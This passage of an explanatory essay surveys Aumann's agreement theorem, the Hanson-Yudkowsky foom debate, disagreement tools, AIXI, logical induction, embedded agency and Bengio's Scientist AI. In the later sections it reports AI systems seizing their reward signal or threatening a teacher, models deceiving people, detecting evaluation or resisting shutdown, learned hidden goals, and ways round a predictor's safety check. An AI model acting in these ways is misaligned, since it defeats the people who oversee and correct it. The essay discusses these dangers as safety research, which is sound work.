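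A card game based on another of Aumann's examples shows why it isn't enough for people to know each other's credences. Someone draws a card from four numbered 1 to 4, and Maya and Tom each judge how likely it is to be either the 1 or the 4. Maya learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Tom learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Maya's credence is 1/2 and Tom's is 1/3.

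Each can already work out the other's probability. Maya knows that the card is low, so Tom must have learned that it isn't the 4. Tom knows that Maya will be at 1/2 whether the card is low or high, but he can't tell whether she knows his probability. When he says "one third", he reveals that the card isn't the 4. If Maya had been told that the card was high, she would now realize it was the 3 and drop to 0. She stays at 1/2, so Tom learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2 himself.

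The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge between Maya and Tom. Maya's credence is the same in every one of them, whatever she has privately learned, so she would have that same credence if she knew only what is common knowledge. This also holds for Tom. If they both knew only that, they would have the same information and the same prior, so their credences must be equal.

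The theorem makes strong assumptions: besides sharing a prior, both people must update by Bayes' theorem, learn only true things, and know all this about each other. Aumann noted that people who respect one another's opinions still disagree strongly. He suggested, as one explanation, that each may suspect the other of the systematic biases Tversky and Kahneman had described two years earlier.

### Whether disagreements are honest

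In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) used the theorem to criticize ordinary arguments. They thanked Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hal Finney, among others, for comments, and all three later wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside Hanson.

Cowen and Hanson argued that similar results hold under much weaker assumptions. The two people can be slightly unsure that they understood each other. They can also have many biases, provided that some part of each mind treats the rest the way a sensible chief executive treats reports from unreliable staff.

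Suppose John says that a passing car was six years old, and Mary then says three. If John takes full account of her answer, she shouldn't be able to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below three. In real arguments she usually can, because John will stay close to his first impression.

But Bayesians with different priors can disagree forever, and philosophers dispute which differences in priors are rational. Cowen and Hanson therefore asked whether people live up to the standards they apply to others. They reasoned that human DNA has far too little room to encode a separate opinion on every subject, but that a single inborn belief that one reasons better than other people could produce endless disagreements once chance had given people different first impressions. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.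 People readily criticize such self-flattery in others, so Cowen and Hanson concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest, mostly because people deceive themselves.

Strictly, this makes persistent disagreement a sign of irrationality only for people who think it irrational to favour oneself without evidence, but nearly everyone does. The argument has some force even for AI risk, where different priors probably explain much of the disagreement. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% who knows equally able people who put it at 1% needs a reason to think their own prior is better.

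### Deferring to others or trusting one's own model

Taking the inside view of a question means modeling its details, while taking the outside view means looking at how similar cases turned out. The community also came to use "outside view" to mean deferring to experts, which is different because experts may have reached their opinion by taking the inside view.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) makes the clearest case for deference. In one example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After sharing all their reasons, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over many such trees would be more accurate than if they sided with either of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because neither has any reason to think the other is the one who is mistaken. He concludes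 that on most subjects people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any equally able person, and should adopt the expert consensus where there is one.

He supports this with the statistics of averaging. The error in the average of ten people's guesses is about three times smaller than the error in a typical single guess, and with a hundred people it is ten times smaller. This works only if their errors are independent, and people who have read the same blogs tend to make the same mistakes.

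Aumann's theorem also doesn't imply that people should average their estimates. If both private tosses of the coin had come up heads, each person's estimate would have been 2/3, and so would the average. But given both heads, they should each estimate 3/4. Averaging makes sense for Adam and Beatrice only because they have already shared their evidence.

Lewis's advice can also lead people to count the same opinion more than once. Suppose Beatrice announces 60% after averaging her own 40% with Adam's 80%. Charlie, whose own judgment is also 40%, then averages all three numbers and gets 60%. This is higher than the 53% average of their separate judgments because Charlie has counted Adam's one and a half times. Some rationalists therefore report an "impression", based on their own view of the evidence, separately from a "belief" that takes other people's views into account. A commenter on *In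 defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn. Up to a point, relying on the crowd's average made each person's guess more accurate, but the more people relied on it, the more slowly the average approached the truth.

Yudkowsky defended trusting one's own model in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He accepted that ordinary people can't beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. But in many institutions, people who notice a mistake gain nothing by fixing it. His main example was the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he believed was far too tight.

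He also argued that modesty, applied consistently, leads to absurd results. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake. If you spend a third of your time asleep and ignore everything that distinguishes waking from dreaming, you should be only 67% sure that you are awake now. A superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient, since everyone who has believed they were far more intelligent than any human has been wrong.

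Yudkowsky does sometimes defer to other people's judgment. He once spent months on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they can't get back, while Anna Salamon wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed badly. Since then he has hesitated to keep disagreeing with her after she has heard his reasons.

The dreaming argument does show that people shouldn't ignore evidence that sets them apart. But this evidence has to be something that mistaken people usually lack. Cranks also feel that they have seen through the experts, so the feeling has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A record of correct predictions would be much stronger evidence. Lewis similarly argues that people who dismiss experts as biased also need to show that they are less biased themselves.

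*How modest should you be?* takes a position between the two. It lets people use the arguments about a subject to decide whose opinion to respect. If several economists rely on an obvious mistake, for example, a reader can reasonably give their opinions less weight. The danger is that people will use this freedom to disqualify everyone who disagrees with them.

### The 2008 debate about a sudden takeoff

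Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about these methods when they debated AI on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. MIRI later published their posts, along with a 2011 live debate, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world far behind.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%.

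Hanson argued from economics and history. He counted only four past jumps in the growth rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that after the next jump the economy might double in a week to a month, but he expected many people and firms to share in the growth. He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

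Yudkowsky thought the right method of prediction depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before the first launch because they understand every part. For ordinary projects, people make better estimates by looking at how long similar ones took. For something truly new, he thought both methods fail, and the best anyone can do is reason roughly from causes, which he called the weak inside view. For instance, all past economic growth depended on human brains that ran at about the same speed. If engineers could think a million times faster, he expected technology to advance faster, but he wouldn't say by how much.

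Yudkowsky expected a foom because an AI that could redesign itself would become better at making the next improvement. People had invented writing and science, but they had never redesigned their own brains. He thought the process might take anywhere from a week to two years. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on his own theory, which nobody had tested on other events and which fitted the origins of farming and industry badly.

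Yudkowsky asked why the two of them didn't agree as Aumann's theorem requires. Suppose you have evidence that a fair coin came up heads, and your credence is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. You tell someone, who replies that theirs is 25%, or 1 to 3. If they fully trusted you, they must have independent evidence that favours tails by 12 to 1, and you should move to 25% too. But if they treated your evidence as worth only 2 to 1, theirs favours tails by only 6 to 1, and you should move to 40% if you still think yours is worth 4 to 1. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust you, and Yudkowsky expected arguments about that to end in "psychoanalysis and noise".

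### How the predictions turned out

In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through the posts and later material looking for predictions that events had since tested. The clearest ones were:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Language models left it far behind |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | Probably brain copies | Probably AI | AI |
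| Will AI projects be able to use one another's improvements? | Yes, as designs become more alike | Mostly not | Most projects adopted similar designs, and improvements spread |
| How much does computing power matter? | A great deal | Much less than algorithms | Developers needed vastly more of it |

According to the review, Hanson did slightly better overall. Yudkowsky's worst miss was his guess that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996.

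They also disagreed about whether an AI would need the knowledge that people have accumulated. In 2017 a DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as strong support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow programs to be able to do this. Language models seem the better test because they are much more general, and they learned from a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky later said he had expected simple designs to work across many subjects, as GPT-3 did, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear prediction of this in the debate.

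Hanson's forecasts of timing look much worse. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that hand-written AI was many decades away, and he estimated from trend projections that brain copies would take two to six decades. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Deferring to experts misled Hanson about when AI would arrive, although well-tested economic ideas helped him predict how the industry would develop.

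Nobody has settled the main question. The near-tie on ForecastBench suggests that several companies now have AI systems of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to one AI far ahead of the rest. But Yudkowsky expected foom to begin when an AI could redesign itself without help, and people still direct and supervise AI research.

### Steelmanning, the ideological Turing test and double crux

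Late in the debate, after a month of exchanges, Hanson described Yudkowsky's vision as a team of geniuses building a god to rule the world. Yudkowsky replied that this was nothing like his view, and the next day he posted a list of his positions without arguments, so that they could at least agree on what he believed. The community has several tools for avoiding this kind of misunderstanding.

Steelmanning means strengthening an opponent's argument before replying to it. It is the opposite of attacking a straw man, a feeble version of the argument. The steelmanner works out what conclusion the opponent wants to support, then repairs mistakes in the argument and adds better evidence. This is a good way to test one's own opinion, because a badly argued claim may still be true.

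Steelmanning works less well in conversation, because the steelmanner tends to replace the opponent's view with one the steelmanner finds sensible. Suppose a sceptic says that AI is "just statistics". A worried listener might improve this into the claim that a system trained on human writing can't become much smarter than people, and then refute that claim. But the sceptic may have meant that AI has no goals of its own, which the refutation doesn't address. The sceptic may also find it condescending to have their argument improved for them.

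The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011. He based it on Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in a written conversation. In Caplan's version, people on both sides of a dispute answer questions as if they held one side's view, and judges who do hold it try to pick out the impostors. Someone who often fools the judges probably knows what the other side believes and how its members express it. In this test, unlike in steelmanning, opponents decide whether someone has represented them fairly. Passing doesn't show that the person has given their arguments any weight, however, and a good mimic might pass without understanding them.

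CFAR taught a method called double crux, which two people use together:

1. They find a claim that one accepts and the other rejects, and make it specific.
2. Each looks for a crux, another belief that would change their mind about the claim if it turned out to be wrong.
3. They compare their cruxes and look for a shared one, which they disagree about and which would change either person's mind.
4. They investigate the shared crux, and if they still disagree, they look for a deeper one.

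Suppose two people disagree about whether a government should require safety tests before companies release AI models. The supporter thinks that testers can find dangerous abilities even when a model hides them, and the opponent thinks they can't. If each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about this, they have a double crux. Researchers could train a model to hide an ability and see whether testers find it. Many disputes have no double crux, because people often have several independent reasons for what they believe, and losing one doesn't change their minds.

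### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament with a project much like a large double crux. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They discussed the risk and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute published the results in 2024.

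Neither side moved much towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organizers calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

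Good cruxes are hard to find partly because two people who agree on how likely an event is can't expect its outcome to bring them closer together. This follows mathematically from the rule that nobody should be able to predict which way their own estimate will move.

Suppose both give the event a 20% chance. The worried person's 20% risk estimate would rise to 40% if it happened and fall to 15% if it didn't. The sceptic's 1% would rise to 3% or fall to 0.5%. The gap between them would be 37 points or 14.5 points, and the average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 19 points, the same as the gap they started with. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the event is, and the two sides in the 2022 tournament mostly agreed about short-run events.

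Dylan Matthews, a journalist who covered the project, argued that the two sides can't have disagreed mainly because they lacked information or hadn't heard opposing views. If that were the main reason, he wrote, so much exposure to both would have changed their estimates more. This seems right, although two months is a short time to give up a view of how the world works.

The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median estimate of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore took the danger seriously but expected it to come much later, or to take a form other than a sudden catastrophe.

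### The charge of insularity

These tools help little if everyone using them shares the same assumptions. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that AI safety grew out of overlapping communities interested in effective altruism and existential risk. They described how its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. The same networks recruit people, fund their work and judge which ideas are good, and their members then carry those ideas into companies and governments.

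If this is right, agreement within the field is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the 2022 tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, so their forecasts were probably less independent than those of experts who had never met. Deference makes the problem worse. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that newcomers in particular tend not to know about the failures in Yudkowsky's record. A newcomer who adopts his estimate and then counts other newcomers' agreement as support for it repeats Charlie's mistake on a larger scale.

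Lewis made a related criticism in the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He said that experts on subjects such as animal consciousness, free will and quantum mechanics are usually unimpressed by the community's answers, even when they agree with the conclusions. By his account, academic decision theorists who had seen MIRI's work in their field had reactions ranging from lukewarm to scathing. He credited the community with one big success, on AI, and little else. One commenter replied that physicists they had talked to weren't so dismissive. Another argued that new ideas can take decades to spread through a field, so a poor reception doesn't prove that they are wrong. Lewis answered that philosophers had tried similar approaches up to a century earlier and most had not been persuaded.

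Defenders of the field can also point to outsiders who came to share its worries. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their names in mainstream AI research. The field also has serious internal critics, including Hanson, and Open Philanthropy has offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk. The prizes are a weaker defence than the converts because the funder chooses the judges.

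Insularity doesn't make the field's arguments wrong, and its members predicted the speed of AI progress better than many of the experts they might have deferred to. But that success is no evidence that they are right about extinction, because their views on it have had no comparable test.

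## The ideal Bayesian reasoner as a model for artificial general intelligence

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI in 2008, nobody knew how to build a machine with general intelligence, so researchers who wanted to make one safe had no design to examine. Many of them instead studied the ideal Bayesian reasoner and pictured any future AI as a rough approximation of it.

Researchers had two reasons besides convenience to model artificial general intelligence as an ideal Bayesian reasoner. First, the Dutch book argument and Cox's theorem suggested that every non-Bayesian way of reasoning has flaws, and a machine able to rewrite its own code would presumably fix the flaws it found. Second, what researchers learned about the ideal might apply to any design, whether it used hand-written rules or neural networks.

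In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted a foundation for general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. They recall that Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess, because each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described a perfect chess program, which searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew from Shannon's description what a practical program should approximate.

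### Solomonoff induction

For prediction, Ray Solomonoff had published such a foundation in 1964. His predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and gives a probability for the next. The sequence could encode anything, including the signal from a camera. The standard arguments for Bayesianism leave the prior open, and Solomonoff proposed a way to fill the gap:

1. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the sequence.
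2. Give each program a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. This is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.
3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Predict the next bit by the combined weight of the programs that remain.

Suppose the data are 01010101, and consider only two of the programs that fit, whose lengths are invented for this example. "Alternate" is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. "Switch" is 15 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. Alternate is 5 bits shorter, so it has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight. Alternate predicts that the next bit is 0 and Switch predicts 1, so the probability of a 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is 1, Alternate is ruled out and Switch gets all the weight. This is ordinary Bayesian updating in which each hypothesis gives the data a probability of either 1 or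 0.

If a program of length ℓ generates the sequence, the predictor's total logarithmic penalty never exceeds ℓ points, however long the sequence runs. This is because that program is never eliminated, so the combined weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2^(−ℓ), and the total penalty is at most −log₂ of that combined weight. By comparison, predicting 50% every time adds a point of penalty for every bit.

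But a program's length depends on the programming language. For any two languages, a fixed program can translate one into the other, so the choice of language stops mattering after enough data. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, though, switching languages can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^1000, and people who predict an unprecedented event don't have enough data to make up for that. Solomonoff made progress by turning the choice of a prior into the choice of a language, but that choice still has to be made.

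### Adding planning to get AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI. In each cycle AIXI takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives this formula for its action in cycle k:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

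It is easiest to read from the right:

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight for a program q. The programs now take the agent's actions as input, so each is a hypothesis about how the world responds to what the agent does.
- U is a computer that can run any program. The sum next to the weight covers every program that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly these observations and rewards. Up to the present they are what the agent has experienced, and after that they are one possible future.
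- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward in that future, up to the agent's last cycle, m.
- The alternating max and Σ look ahead. Each Σ adds up the possible responses of the world, by weight, and each max picks the agent's best action after seeing them.
- argmax returns the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose AIXI has pressed a left-hand button many times, earning a reward of 1 each time, and has never tried the right-hand one. Two programs fit this history, one in which the right button gives no reward and another, two bits longer, in which it gives 3 each time. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so AIXI assigns a 20% chance to the right button giving a reward. With one press left, the right button is worth 0.6 on average, so AIXI presses left. With ten presses left, pressing left throughout earns 10. Trying the right button first earns 30 in total if it gives a reward,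 because AIXI will keep pressing it, and 9 if AIXI has to go back to the left button. The average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9, or 13.2, so looking ahead is enough to make AIXI explore by trying the right button.

Hutter and his student Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, defined a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score. A scaled-down version of AIXI learned to play Pac-Man, noughts and crosses, and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

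The choice of programming language matters for AIXI too, even though Hutter called the agent completely specified. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that with a bad enough language, AIXI expects to lose all future reward if it departs from some fixed routine, so it never tries anything else. One of AIXI's supposed merits was that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter found that this is true of every agent.

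### How the ideal set the research questions

Yudkowsky was already designing AI in Bayesian terms in 2001, when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for the Singularity Institute. He proposed that an AI should be uncertain about its own goals. If a programmer told it that an action was wrong, it would treat this as evidence about what its goals should have been, and update. He later abandoned the design. In 2003 he argued on a mailing list that a computable version of AIXI would do worse than a person in certain games against an exact copy of itself.

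Soares and Fallenstein based a research agenda on failures of this kind. Solomonoff had counted every computable world as possible, treated simpler worlds as more likely, and scored a predictor by its next prediction. Soares and Fallenstein wanted equally exact rules for an agent that is part of the world it is learning about.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent playing against its exact copy should cooperate, because the copy will do the same. But if the agent works out the effect of its choice while holding the copy's choice fixed, it will betray. This game led Soares and Fallenstein to ask how an agent should reason about a choice it doesn't make, and what follows if the other player is only 98% similar to it.

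AIXI's goal raised another difficulty. Its reward is just another input, so a very capable agent of this kind may seize control of that input rather than do what its makers wanted. Hutter had already considered this, and thought a robot run by AIXI might threaten its teacher to get more reward but probably wouldn't tamper with its own reward system, since it would soon die if it did. Soares and Fallenstein wanted goals that refer to the world itself, and used maximizing the amount of diamond as a simple example. The programmers might define diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms, but an agent that learned physics for itself might have a model of the world with nothing in it labelled "atom".

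They didn't think that testing could replace this understanding. In 2002 researchers used simulated evolution to design an oscillating circuit. The process produced a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A much more intelligent system would have many more ways to surprise its designers.

### What the ideal leaves out

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Calculating a program's share of the weight requires knowing whether it will ever output the data, and Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. Running all the programs for longer brings the estimate closer to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close it is. Hutter therefore calls AIXI more a definition than an algorithm. He also devised a version that limits the programs' length and running time, but with a length limit of 100 bits it would still have to check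 more than 2^100 programs at every step.

The ideal reasoner also knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including whether 1,000,003 is prime. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a real agent lacks such knowledge about nearly everything it would need to reason about, such as what a plan will lead to or what a program will do.

AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable programs and is itself uncomputable. An agent built on this pattern might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because under all its hypotheses it goes on receiving observations.

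### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known answer to the problem of logical knowledge is *Logical Induction*, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. They imagined a prediction market in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if its statement is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems, while traders buy and sell according to fixed strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast.

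A trader exploits the market if, across all the outcomes that the proofs so far allow, its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no fast trader can exploit. This standard is weaker than the one in the Dutch book argument, where a bookmaker can punish any inconsistency, even one that would take a million years to find. In a logical inductor, an inconsistency matters only if a fast trader can keep making money from it.

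Suppose the market keeps pricing statements such as "the 10^50th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, although about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader that sells a share in each, keeping its bets small at first, would earn an average of 20 cents per share as the digits become known. Its winnings would grow without limit, so in a logical inductor the price has to settle near 10 cents, provided no fast trader can find a better pattern in the digits. The market thus gives a sensible probability to a statement that is already either true or false.

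Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm for setting the prices. It simulates more and more traders, each with a limited budget, and each day looks for prices at which their combined orders can't make a significant profit however the statements turn out. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change. The researchers proved that if nobody can exploit the market, its prices converge, obey the laws of probability in the limit, and come to predict many theorems long before anyone proves them.

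These guarantees don't ensure good probabilities by any particular date. One could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still qualify. The algorithm solved a problem that earlier attempts had failed to solve, but it is far too slow to use.

### Embedded agency

In 2018 Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also at MIRI, grouped the remaining problems under the name embedded agency. AIXI is like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controls. A real AI is more like a character in the game who has to work out the rules, including the rules that govern its own thinking.

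An agent that decides by looking for proofs about what would follow from each action can get even a trivial choice wrong. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10. If it first finds a proof that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because logicians count an if-statement as true whenever its first half is false. The agent concludes that $5 is better and takes it, which makes the conclusion of the original proof true.

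Demski and Garrabrant described three further problems. An agent smaller than its world can't hold a complete model of it. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor can't check in advance everything the successor will do. And a process that an agent sets up to search for solutions may come to pursue a goal of its own. They explained why each problem was hard but left most of them unsolved.

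### Whether neural networks made this work beside the point

The case for starting early was that people might build a powerful AI without understanding it, and would then have no time to develop the theory. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that their work might be irrelevant, but thought making no preparations was a much bigger risk. They also chose questions that ordinary AI research seemed likely to neglect. This was a reasonable bet for people who didn't know which methods would succeed, though by 2014 neural networks had been winning image-recognition contests for two years.

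Neural networks then became the basis of nearly all advanced AI. Their developers adjust billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well, rather than writing down a prior or a goal, and they can't easily read what the network has learned. Even with a complete theory of how an agent reasons about a world it is part of, they still wouldn't know which numbers to change.

MIRI later conceded much of this. In 2018 it said it was looking for an alternative to the standard way of training neural networks, with new foundations that would make AI easier to understand and align. At the end of 2020 it reported that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in this work to keep it as MIRI's main effort. In 2022 Yudkowsky complained that nobody knew what was going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of modern AI. In 2024 MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of technical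 research, and parted with its agent foundations team. Its leaders thought that neural networks made alignment harder and that the theory wouldn't arrive in time, but MIRI never concluded that its research questions had been confused.

The agenda's predictions have a mixed record. Soares and Fallenstein expected capable agents to have incentives to deceive people and resist correction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which current models deceived people, noticed that they were being evaluated, or resisted shutdown. However, Soares and Fallenstein also saw no reason to expect human motives in machines, which don't share our evolutionary history. Bengio and colleagues think that models trained to imitate human writing plausibly pick up human drives. If so, some of the behaviour that Soares and Fallenstein predicted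 has a cause they didn't anticipate.

The work also influenced research on neural networks. In a widely cited 2019 paper, Garrabrant, Evan Hubinger and others applied the worry about processes with goals of their own to machine learning. They argued that training may produce a network that pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Safety researchers still have to answer that argument, and it may have been the agenda's most useful result.

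Solomonoff's half of the ideal, which concerns prediction, has held up better than one might expect. Developers first train language models to predict text and grade the predictions with the logarithmic score. In 2006, Hutter started a contest for compressing text from Wikipedia because he thought that compressing well requires predicting well and ultimately helps a system act intelligently. The theory was right that prediction could lead to general abilities, although the engineers who achieved this didn't need the theory.

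### Infra-Bayesianism

Some researchers have kept trying to build the theory. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, first set out in 2018, aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that could support a proof that an AI is aligned. She starts from the premise that an agent smaller than its world usually won't have an exactly correct hypothesis among those it considers, though the standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that it does.

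Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 and the odd-numbered bits come from something too complicated to model. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every bit, so its mistakes about the odd bits can make the reasoner abandon a correct view of the even ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that the even bits are 0 and leave the odd bits open. It is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent judges each action by its expected result under the distribution in the set least favourable to that action, then takes the action that does best. The cautious bettor who escaped the Dutch book argument by paying at most 30 cents for a rain ticket and selling one for no less than 80 was reasoning this way about a chance of rain somewhere between 30% and 80%.

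Kosoy also studies traps, which are mistakes that an agent can't undo. In the example with two buttons, trying the right-hand button was a good idea because the agent could go back to the left one. If the right-hand button might destroy the agent, the agent can't safely learn by trying it, and most guarantees about learning no longer apply. By 2023 the agenda had produced a proposal for how an AI could infer a person's values and act on them, but Kosoy said that most of the work was still ahead. That work has to be finished before artificial general intelligence is built, and MIRI's leaders thought their own research would not be finished by then.

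### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to build AI that predicts as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would but does not plan. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his team proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. It would estimate probabilities but have no goals, and it could not choose its answers based on the effects they would have. The team hoped people would use it to speed up science, check the actions of other AI systems, and help build more intelligent AI safely. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it, and told Fortune (2026) that he was now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals.

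The main component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of data. The 2014 agenda sought a theory from which to design an AI, whereas here the theory defines the target and the network is trained to approximate it.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the training data separate facts from claims. Measurements and proofs go in as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. From "a blogger wrote that this drug works", the Predictor should learn to explain why the blogger wrote it, and one possible explanation is that the drug works. It has no reason to imitate the blogger. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for separating facts from claims, but they don't yet give an algorithm for doing so.

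Training must also ignore what the Predictor's answers lead to. A footballer who wants to predict a match correctly can forecast a defeat and then play badly. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after release, a Predictor could similarly learn to make its own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore score it only against data that already exist. It may still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, and the surrounding software uses these forecasts as a safety check. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause serious harm, so the software withholds the figure.

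The newest result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would substantially raise the odds of some specified harm even with the safety check in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If a huge number of randomly initialized Predictors were sorted into narrow bands by how well they meet the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

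Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a major catastrophe would take many consistent false reassurances, which random errors almost never produce. But one hidden goal could produce all of those errors, as in Hubinger's argument about neural networks. They reply that the goal would still have to produce the whole rare pattern, and that training never rewards it, so C should be small too. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C and doesn't prove that C is low. Measuring R directly also looks hopeless, because a random network practically never predicts well enough to fall in the bands that matter.

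One of their own examples shows a limit of the requirement that training ignore consequences. Suppose the Predictor's answers nudge a number up or down, and it must treat both directions symmetrically. It can't steer the number to +5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. But it could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The bound does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges. It also does not cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor. This last gap is serious because anyone with a good enough predictor could put the planner back by asking which of a thousand actions would most probably achieve a goal, then carrying out the best one. The software around the Predictor would have to block such requests, but a competitor could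 leave that software out.

LawZero began with $40 million from donors, far less than the leading AI companies spend. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026. These products will first monitor other companies' AI agents and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm.

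## Whether capable AI systems must maximize expected utility

AIXI maximizes expected reward because Hutter defined it that way. Engineers build real AI systems quite differently, so anyone who uses AIXI to predict how those systems will behave needs a reason to think they will come to resemble it. Yudkowsky and others gave one, known as the coherence argument. They argued that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes make choices that are worse by its own standards, and that a highly capable agent wouldn't keep doing so.

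### Money pumps and the theorems

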